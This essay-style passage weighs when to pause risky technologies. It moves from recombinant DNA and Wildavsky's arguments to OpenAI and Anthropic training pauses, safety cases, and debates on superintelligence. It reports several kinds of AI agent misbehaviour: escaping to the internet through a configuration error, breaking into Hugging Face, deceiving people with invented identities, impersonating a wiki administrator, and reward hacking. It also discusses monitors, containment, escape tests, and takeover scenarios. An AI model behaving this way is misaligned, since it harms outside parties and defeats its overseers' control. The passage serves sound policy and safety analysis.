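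Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had decided to impose the moratorium and then to lift it. The organisers of Asilomar had also left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, was not content with the experts' decision, and in 1976 it made Harvard and MIT suspend the riskier experiments for several months while a panel of residents heard from both sides. The panel let the work go ahead with some extra safeguards, so bringing in outsiders did not lead to a ban.

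James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later regretted it as an overreaction to an imaginary danger. The rules certainly wasted some effort. In 1978 a Harvard team led by Walter Gilbert travelled to Porton Down, a British military research site, because it needed a P4 laboratory to clone the human insulin gene. After weeks of work, the team found that stray DNA had contaminated its samples and that it had cloned the rat gene instead. Scientists working with the new company Genentech succeeded first by building the human gene from chemicals, a method that largely escaped the rules.

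The historian Susan Wright doubts that the evidence alone explains why the rules were relaxed. In *Molecular Politics* (1994) she argues that the Falmouth meeting mostly addressed a narrow question, whether K-12 could cause an epidemic, and that people then cited it as if it had settled the other questions too. Universities and companies also wanted lighter rules. She has a point that people stretched the early findings, but the later record supports the decision, since laboratories have used these methods for decades without the epidemic that people feared. Watson's hindsight is less persuasive, because nobody had done the polyoma test in 1974 and a seven-month delay before Asilomar was a small sacrifice for time to think.

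### The case against stopping too readily

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the best-known general argument against demanding proof of safety in advance. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he said that people mostly become safer by trying things, making mistakes and correcting them. He called the opposite policy "trial without error", in which nobody may try anything until someone has shown it will do no harm. Often only a trial can show this, so the policy prevents people from getting the evidence it requires.

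Wildavsky also argued that the same things cause both benefit and harm. Jogging makes a heart attack more likely during the run and less likely over the rest of the week, so skipping the run to avoid the first danger increases the second. People also can't predict most dangers. He therefore preferred resilience, the ability to recover from whatever goes wrong, and thought wealth and general knowledge were the best sources of it. He allowed for prevention where people could predict a danger well and knew what to do about it.

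The history of growth hormone supports his side. For more than twenty years, doctors treated very short children with hormone extracted from the pituitary glands of dead people. In 1985 American doctors realised that some batches had carried Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, which destroys the brain. More than 200 patients around the world have died of it. A replacement was ready within months because Genentech had been using recombinant DNA to make the hormone in bacteria. If biologists had kept their moratorium for another ten years, some children would have gone on receiving the old hormone and others would have had none.

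The same case also shows how trial and error can go wrong. The disease takes years, sometimes decades, to appear, so doctors repeated the mistake thousands of times before they could learn from it.

The political philosopher Robert Goodin had already stated the general reply in *No Moral Nukes* (1980), an article against nuclear power. He accepted learning from mistakes only where there was good reason to expect them to be small, and where people could recognise and correct them quickly. Wildavsky answered that people can keep mistakes small by keeping trials small. This is a good answer for most tools, and the reasoning behind staged release. It doesn't work if the danger appears only at full scale, as when many AI agents begin to influence one another, or if a single trial could start something that spreads by itself.

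Wildavsky's argument implies that people who want a hold should explain what they will learn from it that they couldn't learn more easily from limited use. Goodin's reply implies that people who recommend learning from experience should also be able to explain how the first bad experience would come to light and why everyone would still be able to learn from it.

### Thresholds and pauses at OpenAI

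AI developers have written down some of their stopping points in advance. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous ability. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could open up new routes to severe harm, so the safeguards must be in place while OpenAI is still developing it. These rules apply only to dangers that meet five criteria, including that the harm would be instantaneous or impossible to remedy.

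In computer security, a model is Critical if, without a person guiding it, it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them, or invent and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system when given only a broad goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out this level for its coming model, Astra. It slowed the work although it had not yet shown that Astra was that capable. Slowing the work in this way is alarm in the sense used here. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this may be the first time a leading developer has committed to slowing one of its own models because of its hacking ability.

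OpenAI had already stopped some training after the Hugging Face incident. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the company's latest models, and a longer hold on its largest planned training run while it tested safeguards on smaller ones. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models.

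OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, in tests led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took over the computer when someone opened a web page. By 1 September, OpenAI had declared Astra Critical and judged its safeguards good enough to release it. In tests that tried to trick the model into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, against 59 per cent for Sol. About one request in twelve still got past the model's own refusals, so the company also relies on separate programs that look for misuse. It released Astra generally but opened advanced security work, the most dangerous use, to a small group of testers first.

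OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, after its new security requirements were in place. Its two announcements describe those requirements in some detail, but neither includes a test result that would have kept the run on hold. Outsiders can see that the company did a lot of work during the pause, but they can't easily tell how close it came to deciding that the work wasn't enough.

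A second pause followed in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company cut its training off from the internet and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. Training resumed on 1 October. The pause was useful, since continued training would have left those flaws in place. But METR and Redwood Research, which had found other weaknesses in the company's internal systems in an earlier review, said in October that they hadn't verified the repairs.

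OpenAI also held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), the company gives this as an example of what it does when it needs more time to meet its safety standards, and it admits that the new requirements slow its releases.

### Anthropic's pledge and its delay

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its safety measures. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The policy now relies instead on published plans for safety work and regular reports on risk.

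The argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead. That could well be true, but the exception makes the response depend on how close rivals are as well as on the tool. The same alarming test result would lead to a pause when rivals are far behind but might not when they are close, even though the model would be equally dangerous. Companies are also most likely to be close during a race, which is when a promise to pause matters most.

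Anthropic then did more than its new policy seemed to require. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company would use the time to improve the model's alignment and protect its parameters from theft, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it had better programs for detecting misuse. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) notes that Amodei called the decision proactive and said that no security incident had prompted it.

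UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) cites a note in which Amodei says smaller research continues during the delay and will make up for some of the lost time. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models. It announced this experiment a few weeks after saying it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. Two weeks is long enough to run many tests, but too short to find a problem that only appears after months of use.

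The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls even Anthropic's standard of caution "woefully inadequate" and objects that a company racing to superintelligence encourages others to race. On the same day as Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people. A fixed limit would be closer to a halt than anything either company has done, but Lotz describes the proposed limits as evolving.

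The biologists who signed the 1974 letter risked losing some priority and prestige, but most of them had no product to sell. AI companies do have products to sell, and they also decide when to stop, what counts as fixed and when to start again. An outside check would make their decisions easier to trust. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a trial, begun in November, in which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire work inside the company to examine its safeguards.

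### Safety cases

The thresholds measure what a model can do, not whether anyone can explain it, so a model nobody understands passes if it is weak enough. Safety cases come closer to testing understanding, because the developer has to give reasons for believing that a system is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given context. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil rigs have long had to write them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that AI developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to release.

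On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI hoped these would eventually amount to full safety cases, which it called "an aspirational north star", but doubted that they could yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

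The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* says that under OpenAI's proposed guidelines, developers should track how often a model recognises a test and block further progress if the rate reaches a set level. They should also keep tamper-proof records of what agents did. The guidelines cover training, not the use of a finished model. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, adds that several senior managers would review each case and any one of them could veto the run. The run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time.

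A developer can write part of such a case without understanding the model. It can assume that the model will try to escape and argue that the surrounding computers would contain it, much as the Los Alamos physicists assumed the worst about nitrogen. OpenAI takes roughly this approach to training, according to its November account, relying heavily on containment because it can't yet fully rely on the model's good behaviour. But the physicists could put an upper limit on the energy, and nobody has a similar limit on how inventive a model may be at finding a way out. A test with today's best models may not show what a better one would find.

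A safety case can also fail because its writers already believe the conclusion. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Engineers had completed a safety case for the fleet the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found it full of errors and said it should have revealed the danger. He blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for thirty years, which reduced the work to paperwork. Giving senior managers a veto offers some protection against this if they are willing to use it, but they work for the company that wants the run to continue.

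### Two signs of misjudgement

Alarm that no finding could remove is one sign that someone has misjudged a tool. In 1976 the biochemist Erwin Chargaff attacked recombinant DNA research in a letter to *Science*. He warned that nobody can recall a new form of life, and asked what right scientists had to interfere irreversibly with the results of evolution. The warning was a claim about danger, and the work on K-12 was relevant to it because a bacterium that can't survive outside the laboratory doesn't need recalling. No experiment on mice could answer his question about rights. Someone can reasonably oppose a technology on moral grounds, but they should say so rather than ask for more safety tests, which would have other people collect evidence that won't change the objector's mind.

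The opposite sign is caution that would never lead to a halt, whatever anyone found. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. This is better than ruling out a halt, but the promise would mean more if he named a result that would change the company's mind.

Even a written stopping rule is useless if the person in charge can always set it aside. After a flight in April 1985, NASA engineers found that hot gas had burned through one of the seals in a space shuttle's booster rockets. NASA imposed a formal "launch constraint", meaning that no shuttle should fly until someone had dealt with the problem. The manager of the booster project waived it for every flight that followed, including *Challenger*'s last.

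## Apply the questions to three uses of AI

NASA's launch constraint forbade shuttle launches but let engineers test the boosters on the ground. A decision about AI can be just as specific, because people can give the same model different jobs. One copy may draft letters, another may operate a company's computers, and a third may write code for the model that will replace it. Nobody can fully explain how the model works inside, but the six questions have different answers for each job.

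### Drafting text that a person checks

Suppose a housing office uses a language model to draft replies to tenants, and a clerk reads every letter before it goes out. Amodei wrote in 2025 that when a model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it chooses certain words, or why it occasionally makes a mistake although it is usually accurate. The clerk can do her job without knowing this. If a letter states that a plumber fixed the boiler on Tuesday, she can look that up.

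The office can soon build its own record, because every draft the clerk corrects is a failure that somebody has seen. What matters to tenants is how many wrong letters reach them. If the office sends $N$ letters, the model makes a mistake in a fraction $m$ of them, and the clerk catches a fraction $c$ of the mistakes, that number is

$$N\,m\,(1-c)$$

Suppose an office sends 2,000 letters a year, its AI model makes mistakes in 5 per cent of the drafts, and a clerk catches nine out of ten of the faulty drafts. Ten wrong letters go out each year. The office then buys a better model that makes mistakes in only 1 per cent of drafts. If the clerk gets used to good drafts and catches only half of the faulty ones, ten wrong letters still go out each year.

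The next letter about a boiler will probably resemble the last one, but a letter about an eviction may not. The drafts may also change with a new version of the model. OpenAI's o3, for example, made things up twice as often as its predecessor. After most failures, the office would only have to apologize. A wrong dose in a hospital letter could kill someone, but it would harm only one patient, and a doctor could catch it in the same way.

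The clerk will notice a mistake only if she has something to compare the draft with. If she reads only a summary of a 400-page contract, she can't see that a clause is missing. Sometimes a correct result isn't enough, because the law also requires an explanation. Amodei gives the example of lenders' mortgage decisions, so a bank might let an opaque model write the letter but not decide the application.

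Ordinary use is appropriate here, as long as somebody also tests the clerk. A manager could put a known mistake into every hundredth draft, count how many the clerk finds, and correct any she misses before the letters go out. If she starts missing them, the office should give her more time or fewer letters. This answer is fairly firm when the person checking the draft knows the facts, because it depends on her knowledge and not on any theory of the model, but it is much weaker for the contract.

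### Giving an agent access to live systems

Now suppose the office lets the model book repairs, pay contractors and write to tenants by itself. The developer can't explain the model any better than before. But the office's engineers understand the booking and payment systems, and they can decide what the model may do in them. They can limit its payments to £500 a day without knowing why it makes any particular payment.

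Agents have a worse record than drafting tools. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes two major incidents besides the break-in at Hugging Face. In the first, agents invented human identities and used them to deceive people during a security test by the UK's AI Security Institute. In the second, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. They imitated its administrator with an account name containing a Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin "e". OpenAI apparently knew about this for months before it told anyone.

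Three incidents aren't enough to calculate a failure rate, because nobody has counted the jobs that went well. OpenAI's simulation gives a rough estimate. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra about once in 1,600 tasks. At that rate, an office that gave its agent 200 tasks a day would have a serious incident about every eight days. The true rate for booking plumbers could be far higher or lower, because the estimate comes from simulated coding tasks judged by an automated monitor.

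The record also gives the office little evidence about what will happen when it adds a new tool or a second agent. In the worst incidents so far, many agents worked together, and nobody could have foreseen that by watching one of them.

The harm a failure could do depends mainly on what the agent can access. The £500 limit caps the office's daily losses from payments, but an agent with email access could still send every tenant's bank details to a stranger. Amodei (2026) notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the Hugging Face incident hurt nobody and did little economic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with the same faults could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

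That forecast is a judgement, and its date is little more than a guess. The danger is still credible enough to plan for, because agents have already taken some of the steps by working together without permission and breaking into a real company. Nobody has yet seen agents keep control of a large number of machines while people try to remove them.

The office would probably notice a missed payment when the contractor complained, but it might never notice that a password had been copied. Even OpenAI, which had far more expertise than any housing office, learned of its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack only after the attack was over.

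So an agent needs limits and monitoring, and the limits should be in software that it can't change. The office could let the agent read records first and later make bookings, which staff can undo. A person would still approve payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. If the agent tried to get round a limit, the office should suspend it even if the attempt did no harm. This advice is reasonably firm for one agent with few permissions, but much less firm for large groups of agents with internet access, because containment has already failed at a company that had strong reasons to make it work.

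### Letting AI build more capable AI

The third use of AI is to design better AI, a process researchers now call recursive self-improvement. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quotes the mathematician Irving John Good's 1965 argument that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so it could set off an "intelligence explosion". In Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026), Zittrain compares the process to a family tree, in which an AI makes a better AI, which then makes its own child. If people also ask each AI to refine the definition of "better", later AIs could be quite unlike the first.

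A partial version already exists. Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, points out that eight times the code doesn't mean eight times the research, because coding is only part of the job. He calculates that if the code is as good as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents have more than doubled what each researcher gets done, though others at METR disagree with him.

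In November METR published a study of Anthropic that the company had commissioned. According to *Iron Makes Iron*, a Hyperdimensional post by Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, METR found that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI had caused roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI would have added 0.8, and the pace without it would be 1.2. Progress would then be about $2/1.2 \approx 1.7$ times as fast with AI as without it.

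METR's researchers had access that few outsiders get. But Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and it redacted the evidence METR found most useful. Ball reports that some sceptics attribute the progress to spending on computing power, which has grown even faster. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training hadn't caused the acceleration, but readers can't check this.

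Whether such a speed-up would feed on itself depends on two things. Suppose each generation of AI makes research $s$ times as fast, while the next improvement takes $d$ times as much work as the last. If building one generation takes a time $T_k$, the next takes

$$T_{k+1} = \frac{d}{s}\,T_k$$

If $s$ is 1.5 and $d$ is 2, a first generation that takes 12 months leads to a second that takes 16 and a third that takes more than 21, so progress slows down even though AI is helping. If $s$ is 2 and $d$ is 1.5, the times are 12 months, 9 months and less than 7. Added up for ever, they come to only

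$$\frac{12}{1 - 0.75} = 48\ \text{months}$$

In practice something else would become the limit before then, such as the time it takes to build data centres.

Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises the debate over which case is more likely. Ramez Naam expects diminishing returns, and the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimate that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. In effect, they think $d$ is large. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, thinks AI research is much like mathematics, where models went from failing at sums in 2023 to solving famous problems in 2026. If METR is right, $s$ has been ahead of $d$ for about a year, but that doesn't show it will stay ahead. Zittrain thinks anyone with a firm timetable is "deluded or selling something", though he adds that some of the boldest guesses of 10 or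 15 years ago have come true.

The answer to the first question is worse here than for the other two uses. The clerk understands the letters and the engineers understand the payment system, but this process produces another model that nobody can explain. People may also stop understanding the research that produced it.

Full automation has no track record. In September 2026 Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, noted that the highest level of automation on Anthropic's own chart still stood at 0 per cent. A month earlier, he and his colleague Sayash Kapoor had reported in *At a glance*, based on two case studies, that agents couldn't yet do open-ended AI research. A record of partial automation would not easily carry over to full automation, because people would no longer make many of the decisions and each new model would be designed to differ from the last.

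Some estimates of the possible harm go as far as ruin. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until safety and security are much better. thezvi himself thinks it is possible but unlikely that people will permanently lose control in 2027. These estimates are less well supported than the nitrogen calculation, but testers might well miss a fault that one model passed on to the next, especially since models can often tell when they are being tested.

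The fitting response is to hold off on fully automating AI research, and to limit and monitor partial automation. People who disagree about much else agree on holding off on full automation. Ball fears that worry about recursive self-improvement will lead to bans on ordinary uses of AI in AI research, but he supports laws to stop companies from handing control of that research to AI. Narayanan says it would be better to regulate the closed loop of AI self-improvement than to limit computing power. He also quotes OpenAI's position that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely".

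The finished process has no track record, and there is no safe way to test it. That makes the case for a hold fairly firm, even without a prediction of disaster. It is less clear when the hold should begin, because companies automate research one task at a time.

| | Checked drafts | Agent on live systems | AI that builds AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone fully explain the model? | No | No | No |
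| Who can judge its work? | The reader | Engineers, in part | Perhaps nobody, in the full version |
| Record | Long and easy to extend | Short, with serious failures | None for the full version |
| Does the next use resemble the last? | Usually | Only with the same tools and number of agents | No |
| Worst credible harm | Usually one person or firm | Wide, if access is wide | Ruin |
| Would anyone stop it in time? | Usually | Sometimes | Unknown |
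| Response | Ordinary use | Limits and monitoring | Hold on full automation |

### Yudkowsky and Soares: stop before superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares fear artificial superintelligence, which they describe as "smarter than humanity collectively", not the kind of AI the housing office uses. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) explains that they weren't worried about any AI that existed when they wrote their book. They believe that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die.

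Yudkowsky and Soares start from the fact that developers grow AI systems rather than craft them. Training rewards success, and a system that succeeds well acts as if it wants things, much as a chess program acts as if it wants to protect its queen. But developers can't choose exactly what the system will want. Similarly, evolution favoured people who survived and had children, and those people ended up loving ice cream. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to acquire similarly odd goals, to see little use for people and to win any conflict with them. They therefore want an international treaty to monitor most high-performance AI chips and shut down any research that could lead to superintelligence.

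The conclusion depends on whether the next use resembles the past ones. Developers must do all their testing while an AI is too weak to kill everyone, and what they learn must still hold once it is strong enough to do so. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a space probe, whose defects often show only after launch.

Kraus doubts there would be such a clean break. If AI improves in small steps, developers could use each generation to help make the next one safe. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI people can safely test is in a different situation from one that could kill them, even if each generation helped to align the next. They also say any AI clever enough to solve the problem for us would be too dangerous to trust.

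They are right that, if AI keeps getting stronger, there must be a first system whose failure would be fatal, and nobody can rehearse that failure. Methods that worked on the system just before it may fail, as happened with the Ariane 5, but they won't necessarily, since plenty of larger rockets have flown on adapted designs. The argument justifies treating superintelligence as a possible cause of ruin, but not the 99.5 per cent chance of dying because of AI that Yudkowsky once gave a *New York Times* columnist.

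### Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu: make a prediction

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. Their reply, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), argues that nobody can test Yudkowsky and Soares's theory. If an AI behaves badly, Yudkowsky and Soares count that as evidence of alien goals, but if it behaves well, they say it may be playing a role. By that reasoning, a colleague who is kind to everyone in the office might be planning to harm them.

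They also reject the comparison with evolution. Natural selection can change only the genome, which holds none of what a person learns during life. Training adjusts every parameter of a network directly, so they compare it to how a brain learns. A child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest, for example, will very probably condemn it too. They think even the bad behaviour that Yudkowsky and Soares list, such as blackmail, cheating and praise of Hitler, looks human rather than alien.

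Barnett and colleagues rely heavily on AI's record so far. Millions of people use AI every day in situations that were not in its training data, and almost nobody has caught it plotting to kill everyone. Developers made language models much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them, finding problems and fixing them. Barnett and colleagues expect this to continue because power comes in degrees. Microsoft, for example, is too powerful for anyone to simply switch off but not powerful enough to take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle range, in which people can still correct mistakes.

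One commenter on their essay replied that some dangers won't appear until models are very capable, so arguments about them have to rely on logic. Taleb and colleagues made a similar point about ruin. Another commenter said that an AI needn't be alien to be dangerous, since one superintelligent human with selfish aims would be bad enough.

Barnett and colleagues already answer the first reader in their essay. They say it would be unreasonable to demand an actual hostile superintelligence as proof, and ask only that a theory about AI training make some predictions that people can check on existing systems. That is a fair request, and critics could meet it in part. For example, if training makes models safer only on the surface, serious misbehaviour should fall less steadily in unfamiliar situations than in familiar ones.

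They wrote in November 2025, eight months before the Hugging Face incident. The incident partly supports each side. They had called reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a high score, one of the most plausible future risks, and the agents were doing just that. OpenAI then found causes in its training and changed its safeguards, as they would expect. But its agents attacked a company outside the test before anyone stopped them, and fixing problems after release works only while the problems are small enough to fix.

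### Amodei: slow down and look inside

In 2025 Amodei described a race between interpretability and model intelligence. He wanted something like a brain scan that would reliably find lies, attempts to gain power and other faults in models, and he bet that researchers would have one within 5 to 10 years. But he thought AI equal to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. He called it basically unacceptable for people to be totally ignorant of how such systems work. He hoped that restrictions on selling advanced chips to China would give democracies a lead of a year or two, and that they could use some of that time for interpretability.

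These numbers don't quite fit together, because if the powerful systems came in 2027 and democracies could delay them by two years, interpretability would still be at least a year late by his own bet. He also set Anthropic a more ambitious goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. In September 2026 he wrote that people still understood only a tiny fraction of what happens inside the models, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026).

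In the same essay, he called for slower development. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could have learned little about the dangers from such weak models. Studying them, he says, would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. By 2026 researchers could learn a great deal from their models, so he believes an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that the extra time would also be used for testing and for running the companies more carefully.

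Amodei's position depends mostly on whether people could notice a failure and stop it in time. He wrote in November that stopping AI development altogether is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build it first and people would lose its benefits. He thinks the risk of disaster depends on how carefully people build AI, so he rejects the comparison to rolling dice with fixed odds. He proposed a law that would require companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit outside evaluators. It would also limit how fast AI may improve itself and how fast the most advanced models progress.

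In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares Amodei to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes slowing to 50. He thinks the driver should stop. After Anthropic announced its 14-day wait for each new model, he said he should have written 85 instead of 50. If six more model generations come before the danger point, as he assumes, the waits would total only 84 days.

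Amodei called the wait a small first step, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026) reports that he expects it might grow. He can also point to pressure from rivals. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) explains that a company may lose customers, investors and researchers with each week of delay, so no company wants to slow down first, even if they would all like to slow down. This is a good reason for a law but a weaker reply to Häggström, who could accept it and ask for a law that stops everyone.

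thezvi makes this point more precisely. The worry about China applies to a pause that China doesn't join, so Amodei should say whether he would want a pause that included everybody. thezvi also finds no explanation in the essay of why Amodei believes AI can be built safely. Without one, a reader can't tell whether 50 kilometres an hour is slow enough.

### Narayanan and Kapoor: manage it as a normal technology

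Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They mean that AI is a tool that people can and should keep under control, and that this takes neither drastic laws nor a technical breakthrough. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the word doesn't mean minor. Like Wildavsky, they favour resilience, and they want governments to reduce uncertainty. They think drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be normal, for instance by increasing inequality.

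They expect the largest effects to take decades. In Mounk's interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says many bottlenecks lie between a more capable model and a changed economy. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* illustrates this with two systems. AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself. The self-driving car company Waymo had spent about twenty years on development and still didn't offer rides on motorways or in snow, because it had to test every step on real roads.

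If most uses of AI are like Waymo's, failures will happen one at a time and people will be able to recover from them, so the position depends on how bad a failure could be. The position suits the housing office well, and it suits the office's agent fairly well because the office decides how much access to give it.

AI research may be more like AlphaZero, because a company that uses AI to improve AI doesn't have to wait for hospitals, courts or drivers to adopt it. Slow adoption didn't protect Hugging Face either, because the agents that attacked it were not a product.

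Narayanan largely accepts that recursive self-improvement could be an exception. In his July talk *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he said that the normal view holds unless there is some discontinuity, and gave self-improvement as his example. But he doesn't think self-improvement is close. In September he noted that many software companies now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need people and release products only moderately faster. He expects research to go the same way, with people doing the work that nobody can specify as a task. He welcomes this bottleneck because it keeps people in control, which he thinks they could lose if AI reached full self-improvement.

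That puts Narayanan closer to Amodei than the title of his essay suggests. Both would let companies keep using AI in research but stop them from closing the loop. But Narayanan relies on a human bottleneck that he expects to last, while Amodei thinks people may have to preserve it by law, against strong commercial pressure.

### Facts and the burden of proof

Some of these disagreements are about facts. The speed of AI progress matters a great deal to Amodei, who fears that AI will advance faster than safety work, and to Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect society to have decades to adapt. If METR could repeat its study every few months and publish the evidence, the two sides would probably disagree less. Yudkowsky and Soares would hardly change their view. They make few forecasts about timing, and they compare AI to captive dragons that will roast their owners once fully grown, however long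 that takes.

Whether people can confine the harm is also a question of fact. Testers can order agents to break out of a restricted environment, as OpenAI did in September. If an agent gets out, the environment is unsafe. A failed attempt is weaker evidence, because a better model might succeed. Barnett and colleagues would still learn something from a long series of failed attempts by better and better models. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that the model that matters is the next one, which the series doesn't include.

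These writers would disagree about who has to prove what even if they agreed on the facts. Yudkowsky and Soares put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to build superintelligence. Barnett and colleagues put it on those who predict doom, and Narayanan and Kapoor put it on those who want drastic measures. Amodei divides it. He wants companies to assess their risks and let outsiders check, but he would let development continue while they do, and stop only if he came to believe that AI can't be built safely. He sounds alarmed in his essays, but the policy he proposes is mostly cautious, apart from the limits on self-improvement.

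A review that METR (2026) published in May shows how much the burden of proof matters. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research. METR's reviewers saw unpublished material and concluded that the company's report didn't adequately support this, though they did not conclude that the risk was high. Two people who accept everything in the review could still disagree about whether it is a reason to hold back, depending on whether they put the burden of proof on the developer or on its critics.
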